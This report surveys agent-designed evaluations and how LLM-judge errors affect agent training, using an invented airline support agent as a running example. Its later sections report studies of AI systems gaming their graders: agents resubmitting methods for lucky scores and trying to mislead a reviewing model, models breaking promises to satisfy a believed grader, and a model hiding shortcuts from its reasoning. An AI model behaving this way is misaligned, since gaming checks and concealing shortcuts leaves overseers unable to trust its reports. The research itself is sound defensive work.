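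Spending more on each run did not reliably help. Grok's 107 questions cost less than $9 to run on all the candidates, while Fable 5.1's 110 cost $109. Models ran out of space on the hardest questions from Grok's designer, so it replaced those questions with short problems that a program could grade. Fable 5.1's designer kept long professional tasks and used a paid judge to score them.

Each designer had only one run, so the table can't show which model is the best designer. A second attempt by the same agent might have produced quite different questions. The agents also used two harnesses, Codex and Claude Code, so differences between the agents don't come from the models alone.

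### Repairs and remaining faults

Pilots helped the designers find real defects. In one of Astra's pilots, a model scored 11 out of 12 on a business memo because it left out an average that the rubric required but the question never requested. Astra then asked for the average in the question. It also relaxed a rubric that accepted only one way of moving a company's systems to the cloud, although the question allowed several. GLM-5.3 corrected wrong answers in its own answer key.

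Other changes were sensible but had little effect. Kimi K3 added five hard coding problems after models scored close to the maximum, and Astra added tasks that require tracing a program through several files. When Zhang and colleagues removed each group of questions in turn and recalculated the results, they found that Kimi K3's hard problems had raised concordance but slightly lowered pairwise agreement. Astra's new tasks had left pairwise agreement unchanged.

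Several faults survived into the final evaluations.

- Answers were cut off. In Astra's eight spreadsheet tasks, 46 of 96 responses reached the length limit without giving a final answer. Yet removing these tasks lowered pairwise agreement for office work by 12.6 points. They helped to rank the models, but partly by measuring which ones finished within the limit.
- The money ran out. The ninth designer, Claude Fable 5, wrote an evaluation so expensive that it had produced only 20 of the 39 required scores when it hit the spending limit.
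- A few questions dominated. Six of Grok's 20 office-work questions carried 94% of the weight for that score. Three of the strongest candidates all scored 100%, so the evaluation couldn't tell them apart.
- Some questions gave away the answer. One of DeepSeek's asked how many letters a word contained and also supplied the exact text to return. A model that copied the text would pass, much like an agent that repeats the instruction in ClawEnvKit's database task.

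Grok clearly fitted its weights too closely to the visible data. It had searched for weights that reproduced the known order of three models and the gaps between them. Three models form only three pairs, and a random order gets all three right one time in six. When Zhang and colleagues weighted all the questions equally, using the same answers from the 12 candidates, concordance rose from 22.2 to 37.0 and pairwise agreement stayed at 76%. The gain in concordance was larger than the gap between the best and worst designers. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default when the designer has only a few models to learn from.

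More questions also made the results steadier. Across random subsets of questions from three of the designs, pairwise agreement typically varied by about 3 points with 30 questions and about 1.4 points with 90. Part of this drop is due to overlap, because any two subsets of 90 questions from a set of about 110 share most of their questions.

### What agreement with a benchmark proves

A high score in this study means that an evaluation reproduces other benchmarks' results, including their mistakes. One of the hidden targets is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that experts had already screened for faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which still found tests that were too narrow or too broad. An evaluation that accepted a correct fix rejected by one of these tests would be more accurate but could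 agree less with the target.

Replacing the target benchmark doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor and later audited it for flaws too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A target benchmark that separates models well when an agent designs its evaluation may therefore separate them poorly within a year.

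Agreement with several benchmarks may also be weaker evidence than it seems. *BenchScope* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between two established tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, so matching both provides little more evidence than matching one. Strong models tend to do better than weak ones on almost any reasonable test, which is probably why 120 random questions did so well. The candidates in Zhang and colleagues' study ranged from GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Gemma 4 31B. An evaluation can rank such different models correctly and still fail to distinguish two versions of the same airline agent.

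An evaluation can also be checked against users' behaviour. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compares a fixed test of code-review tools with what developers did when they used the tools at work. Across 11 tools, the two rankings by precision had a correlation of 0.69. The developers' behaviour isn't ground truth either, because different tools may review different kinds of code. But its errors have different causes from a test set's, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar benchmarks.

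No public benchmark covers the airline's own policies, but its developers can create a small target. They can take six versions of the support agent, including some deliberately damaged, for example by removing the baggage rules or the tool that looks up fares. People label a sample of episodes from each version, and the developers hide those labels from the agent that designs the evaluation. They then check whether the evaluation's scores rank the versions in the same order as the labels.

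A random order of six versions would get at least 13 of the 15 pairs right less than 3% of the time. With four versions, it would get at least five of the six pairs right one time in six. The versions need to differ by more than the margin of error in the human labels, or the correct order will be uncertain. Some versions should also have the kind of small fault the airline expects in practice, such as a misread fare rule.

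## Using the scores to improve the agent

The airline's developers want an agent that makes fewer mistakes, and the scores can help produce one. A verdict can trigger another attempt at the same task or change how the agent behaves from then on. Either way, the judge's errors affect the agent itself as well as the estimate of how good it is.

In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort self-improvement methods by what they change. Some adjust the model's weights, which is slower but more lasting. Others change its instructions, memory, tools or control code, which is usually faster and easier to reverse. Yang and colleagues treat automatic evaluation as a layer over the whole improvement loop, from collecting data to refining answers, so a poor judge can do harm at any stage.

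Suppose the airline's agent waives a $75 change fee that the passenger owes, and the judge wrongly passes the episode. The consequences depend on how the developers use the verdict.

- Retrying with feedback: when the judge fails an attempt, the agent reads the reason and tries again. Here the judge passed the attempt, so there is no retry and the mistake stands. Other passengers are unaffected.
- Keeping lessons in memory: the agent stores a note about what worked, such as "waive the fee if the passenger mentions an illness". It may then repeat the mistake in similar conversations until someone deletes the note.
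- Rewriting instructions or tools: a model edits the agent's prompt or code, and the developers keep the version with the best score. The false pass counts in favour of a version that gives away fees. If they deploy it, every passenger gets that version, although they can restore the old one.
- Training on episodes judged successful: the waiver becomes an example for the agent to imitate. Removing its influence later means training again without it.
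- Reinforcement learning: the verdict is a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The agent waives more fees, collects more false passes, and receives more reward for waiving fees.

### Retrying and imitating

Pan and colleagues tested retrying and imitation in 2024. In the retry experiment, a GPT-4 agent attempted the website tasks in WebArena. If the judge failed an attempt, the agent wrote an explanation of the failure and tried again, for up to three rounds. The agent solved 15.6% of the tasks without retries and about 20% with GPT-4V as the judge, a relative increase of 29%. GPT-4V agreed with the benchmark's checks on 80.6% of tasks. A weaker judge, with 74.4% agreement, produced a relative increase of 16%.

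False fails seemed to do more harm than false passes in this experiment. An agent that had succeeded and then had to try again nearly always failed the second time, while an agent given a false pass only lost the chance to correct a mistake. Pan and colleagues call this finding preliminary, but it makes sense for the airline too. If the judge wrongly fails a live agent that has already issued a refund, the agent may issue another.

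To train an agent by imitation, Pan and colleagues first collected 737 trajectories from an agent called CogAgent on 80 iPhone tasks. They then trained it on only the steps that a judge had marked as bringing it closer to its goal. The trained agent completed 14 of 52 new tasks, compared with 8 before training and 11 after training on every step. The difference of three tasks could be chance, but a larger experiment on Android phones had a clearer result. In that experiment, the agent completed 15 of 96 tasks before training. Over three training runs, it averaged 18.9 after training on every step and 26.0 after training on only the selected steps.

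A mediocre judge can help in this way because the examples it passes only need to include a smaller share of failures than the full set. In the airline's audit, 40 of 100 episodes were failures, but the judge passed 64 episodes, of which only 10 were failures. Training on the passed episodes would therefore cut the share of bad examples from 40% to 16%. Even human demonstrations can need filtering, since about 36% of those that Pan and colleagues checked had failed.

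The remaining 16% are a concern because they are failures that the judge passed. An agent that imitated the passed episodes perfectly would succeed 84% of the time, and most of its failures would be of kinds that the judge tends to pass, so a second round with the same judge would do little to reduce them. Gan and colleagues' certified filtering wouldn't help either, because it certified only failures, and imitation requires successful episodes.

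### How the judge's errors affect reinforcement learning

A common method of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization, has the agent attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

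Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the airline's agent fails all eight attempts at a difficult task. If the judge marks all eight as failures, the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing. If the judge wrongly passes one, only that attempt has a positive advantage, so training makes the agent more likely to repeat it. False passes may therefore do the most harm on tasks the agent can't yet solve, where there are no true successes to reinforce as well.

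In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how judge quality affects training. They first built MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 trajectories from phone tasks in 59 apps, and had two to four people label each trajectory. They combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The most accurate judge used a simple method: Gemini 3 Flash read the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots. More elaborate methods did not consistently do better.

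They then trained the same small phone agent with four sources of reward: a rule-based checker and the simple judge running on three models. The rule-based checker scored the final results in all four cases. The two verdict columns in this table are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Wang, Gu and colleagues report for the relevant part of their benchmark.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | True successes passed | Failures passed | Agent's success on easy tasks | Agent's success on all tasks |
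|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 87% | 1% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 94% | 9% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 76% | 3% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 94% | 14% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

More accurate judges produced better agents, but the first row overstates the effect. The rule-based checker both trained and scored the agent in that row, which gave it an advantage on this test. The gap between the best and worst of the three model judges is smaller, at 5.5 points on the easy tasks.

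The last two rows show judges with the same accuracy but opposite weaknesses. GPT-5.2 passed few failed attempts but rejected a quarter of the successful ones, and the agent trained with it did slightly better than the one trained with the more permissive Qwen judge. This fits the idea that false passes do more harm in training than false rejections, although they seemed to do less harm in Pan and colleagues' retries. The evidence is weak, because the table uses each agent's best checkpoint (a copy saved during training), and at the end of training both agents solved 25.9% of all tasks. Wang, Gu and colleagues describe the comparison as only suggestive.

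Developers can choose which error to reduce by combining judges. With GPT-5-mini, passing an episode when at least three of the six methods voted for success gave a precision of 90.0% and found 93.3% of the successes. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but found only 67.4% of the successes. The stricter rule may therefore work better as a reward but worse as a measurement. Across the 30 judges, precision did not correlate with how well a judge ranked agents, while F1, which also accounts for missed successes, had a correlation of 0.90.

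### Finding weaknesses and training on them

In the methods described so far, the tasks stay the same while the agent improves. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) also generate new tasks after each round, aimed at whatever the agent got wrong. Their collection contains 1,978 environments, each with a set of working tools and a database that an agent assembled from the web. Every task comes with either a rubric or a program that checks the result, and they keep a task only if a test agent succeeds in at least two of five attempts.

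1. They draw five environments from each of 20 categories and generate fresh tasks in them.
2. The current agent attempts the tasks, and the rubrics and programs score it.
3. A diagnosis agent reads the failed episodes, the error counts for each environment and the tools' documentation. It lists the weakest environments and describes what the agent is missing, such as how to update a record correctly.
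4. The task generator writes new training tasks from these descriptions. It can also enlarge a database that is too simple to exercise the missing skill.
5. The agent trains on the new tasks by reinforcement learning, and the next round begins.

CUA-SEE also directs new tasks at an agent's weak points, but it uses them for testing, while *Agent-World* uses them for training. An environment that exposes a weakness in one round supplies training tasks in the next, so the loop's own scores can't show whether the agent has improved in general. Dong, Lu and colleagues therefore measured progress on outside benchmarks: τ²-Bench for customer service, BFCL-V4 for tool calls, and the database part of MCP-Mark. They ran the loop on their own agent and on EnvScaler-8B, an agent from another project.

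| Agent | Round | τ²-Bench | BFCL-V4 | MCP-Mark databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-World-14B | Before the loop | 60.2% | 52.4% | 29.5% |
| | After one round | 63.5% | 54.9% | 36.3% |
| | After two rounds | 65.4% | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| EnvScaler-8B | Before the loop | 37.9% | 47.6% | 9.5% |
| | After one round | 40.2% | 49.1% | 13.9% |
| | After two rounds | 41.6% | 50.0% | 15.1% |

Every score rose in both rounds, but by less in the second. (The paper's text gives different τ²-Bench figures for Agent-World-14B, 45.3% rising to 50.5%, but the total gain is the same 5.2 points.) The loop also helped an agent it wasn't designed around, which is reassuring. However, the table compares each agent only with earlier versions of itself. The same amount of extra training on randomly chosen tasks might have produced some of the gain, so we can't tell how much the diagnosis contributed. Two rounds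 are also too few to show whether the improvement would last.

### Letting agents search for the training method

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invent methods of training small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour each time, read the scores and tried again.

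For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing very well on the others. This seems to matter, because methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalize.

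Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept the evidence for training and the evidence for measurement apart in several ways.

- A separate evaluator scored the trained models, and the agents never saw the test questions.
- A method failed if it significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
- Another model read the code before each run, and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model.
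- The agents didn't know that one further benchmark existed. The researchers used it to choose among the leading methods.
- They then tested the chosen method with Petri, whose results had played no part in choosing it.

The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also did better in almost all of the Petri audits, and their gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people had proposed any. The comparison favored the agents, because they could revise their ideas after seeing the scores, while the researchers submitted each idea only once. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, and the best of many noisy scores usually overstates how good the method is.

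The airline would have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose its developers try ten new prompts that are all equally good and score each on the same 100 tasks. Run-to-run variation gives each score a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the highest of the ten will be about 2.6 points too high on average. A new set of runs would remove this apparent gain.

Some agents understood this and exploited it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and one of these reruns reached the top three for the failure it targeted. Ten of the 39 involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, eight involved attempts to mislead the model that reviewed proposals, and some involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the flagged methods was among those the researchers reported.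 The monitor may have missed subtler cases, and the agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best method reached 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Here Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the small models' Petri results.

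### When self-made labels get worse

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents worked against benchmarks that other people had written. When a system writes both the questions and the answers, its answers can become less accurate over repeated rounds. *R-Zero* (2025) is a well-studied example. Two copies of a model train in turn, one writing mathematics questions and the other solving them. Nobody supplies the answers, so the solver answers each question several times and its most common answer becomes the training label. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, label accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

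Harder questions explain part of such a fall, because the question writer is rewarded for finding problems the solver is unsure about. In another self-training system, *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote labels dropped to 35% by the fifth round, which the paper attributes to increasing difficulty. But in *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that many of R-Zero's later questions had no right answer. They had GPT-5.6 Sol check 200 questions from each round, and the share that were valid, meaning neither ambiguous nor contradictory, fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

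R-Zero's filter made this worse. It keeps questions on which 30% to 80% of the solver's answers agree, to select problems of moderate difficulty. A question with a missing condition also produces scattered answers, so it can pass the filter along with good hard problems. In the fifth round, only 27.6% of the questions that passed the filter were valid. The questions had also become repetitive, with three types accounting for 59.5% of a sample.

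Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether the invalid questions harmed training. They trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The solver trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.5% for the other. Over a longer run, R-Zero's average rose from 46.2% to 49.1% by the third round but fell to 34.6% after ten, a decline that developers would have missed if they had stopped after three rounds.

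To remedy this, they train the solver to recognize invalid questions before the loop begins, using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. During the loop, the solver rejects such questions, and a frozen copy of the original model checks for repetition. With these changes, the average score was still at its highest in the tenth round, 5.75 points above the starting model. The loop ran without further help from the stronger model, but it depended on those initial labels. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) also starts with some labelled data, and its self-generated labels became more accurate over three rounds.

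Another option is to train the judge along with the solver, as *J-Zero* (2026) does. An independent evaluator checked its labels in every round and preferred the answer labelled as better in more than 60% of comparisons, excluding ties. Guessing would give 50%, so the labels were informative but far from reliable.

These systems mostly train models to answer questions, where a wrong label affects one answer. *Dr. Zero* (2026) also pairs a question writer with a solver, but it trains agents that search for information. The airline would face a similar risk if it rewarded its task generator for writing tasks the agent fails.

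### When the agent learns to satisfy its grader

An unchanged judge can become less accurate because training changes the kinds of mistakes the agent makes. Suppose the airline's agent handles 60% of fee disputes correctly, makes an obvious mistake in 38%, and in the other 2% makes a mistake while assuring the passenger that everything is settled. The judge passes 90% of the correct episodes, 10% of the obvious mistakes and 95% of the reassuring ones, so at first it misses only 14% of the failures. Reinforcement learning favours the reassuring mistakes because they pass more often than correct episodes and so earn more reward. If they replace all the obvious mistakes, the judge misses 95% of the failures, and the agent's pass rate rises from 60% to 92% even though it still handles only 60% of disputes correctly.

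The agent in this example doesn't need to know what a judge is. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether training can also teach a model to act on its beliefs about the grader. This is hard to tell from behaviour alone, because a model whose goal is to please the grader and one whose goal is to do the task act alike whenever the grader rewards good work.

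They therefore changed what the model believed by training it on invented documents, because a model might disbelieve a statement in its prompt or recognize it as a test. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

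The models were checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers, though the strength of the trend varied. The results suggest that a good score from a judge may partly reflect the model's prediction of what the judge will score highly. They don't show how a released model would behave, because released models also go through safety training.

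Trying to correct this through the model's written reasoning can backfire. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The airline's developers can read the agent's reasoning to find problems, but they should keep it out of the reward. Agents may also look for information about the scoring, as the evaluator METR reported in August 2026.

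### A procedure for repeated rounds

The airline can improve its agent over several rounds and still notice when the scores stop meaning what they did at the start.

1. Divide the tasks into three sets before the first round: one for training, one for comparing versions, and one for a single final test. Keep variants of the same request in the same set.
2. Use one judge for training and another for measurement. The measuring judge should come from a different model family and should rely on a state check wherever possible. The agent should never receive its verdicts or explanations. The simulated passengers used for measurement should also run on a different model, since an agent can adapt to a simulator as well as to a judge.
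3. After each round, run the new version on fresh tasks of the same kinds and in the same proportions. Have people label 200 of these episodes, one per task, without seeing any verdict. At six minutes each, this takes 20 hours.
4. Run both judges on the same 200 episodes and recalculate their sensitivity and specificity. The previous round's figures describe an agent that made different mistakes.
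5. Calculate how far the training judge overstates success, and stop if this gap has grown by more than chance would explain:

gap = share the training judge passes − share people pass

In the airline's earlier audit, the differences between the judge's verdicts and the human labels had a variance of about 0.16. With 200 episodes, the standard error of the gap is √(0.16 / 200) = 0.028, and the standard error of a change in the gap between two rounds is about 0.04. A sensible rule is therefore to stop when the gap has grown by more than 8 points (two standard errors) since the start.

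In this invented example, the developers ignored the rule and carried on to the fourth round.

| Round | Training judge | Measuring judge | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 64% | 62% | 60% | 4 points |
| 1 | 71% | 68% | 66% | 5 points |
| 2 | 78% | 73% | 70% | 8 points |
| 3 | 86% | 75% | 69% | 17 points |
| 4 | 91% | 76% | 64% | 27 points |

The rule would have stopped them after round 3, when the gap was 13 points larger than at the start. The human labels alone would not have been enough to decide whether to stop, because a fall from 70% to 69% is well within the margin of error. The gap gives an earlier warning because it compares two verdicts on the same episodes. The measuring judge's scores were still rising slightly in round 4, so they can't replace the human labels.

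When the rule applies, the developers should return to the version from round 2 and read the episodes that the training judge marked as passes but people marked as failures. If most of these episodes involve waived fees, the developers can add a state check for fees or add a specific question about them to the judge's rubric. They should test the revised judge on newly labelled episodes before resuming training.

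Once developers have chosen a version of the agent, they run it on the final, held-out set of tasks and report the result. If they change the agent after seeing that result, those tasks are no longer held out, and they need a new set to test the next version.
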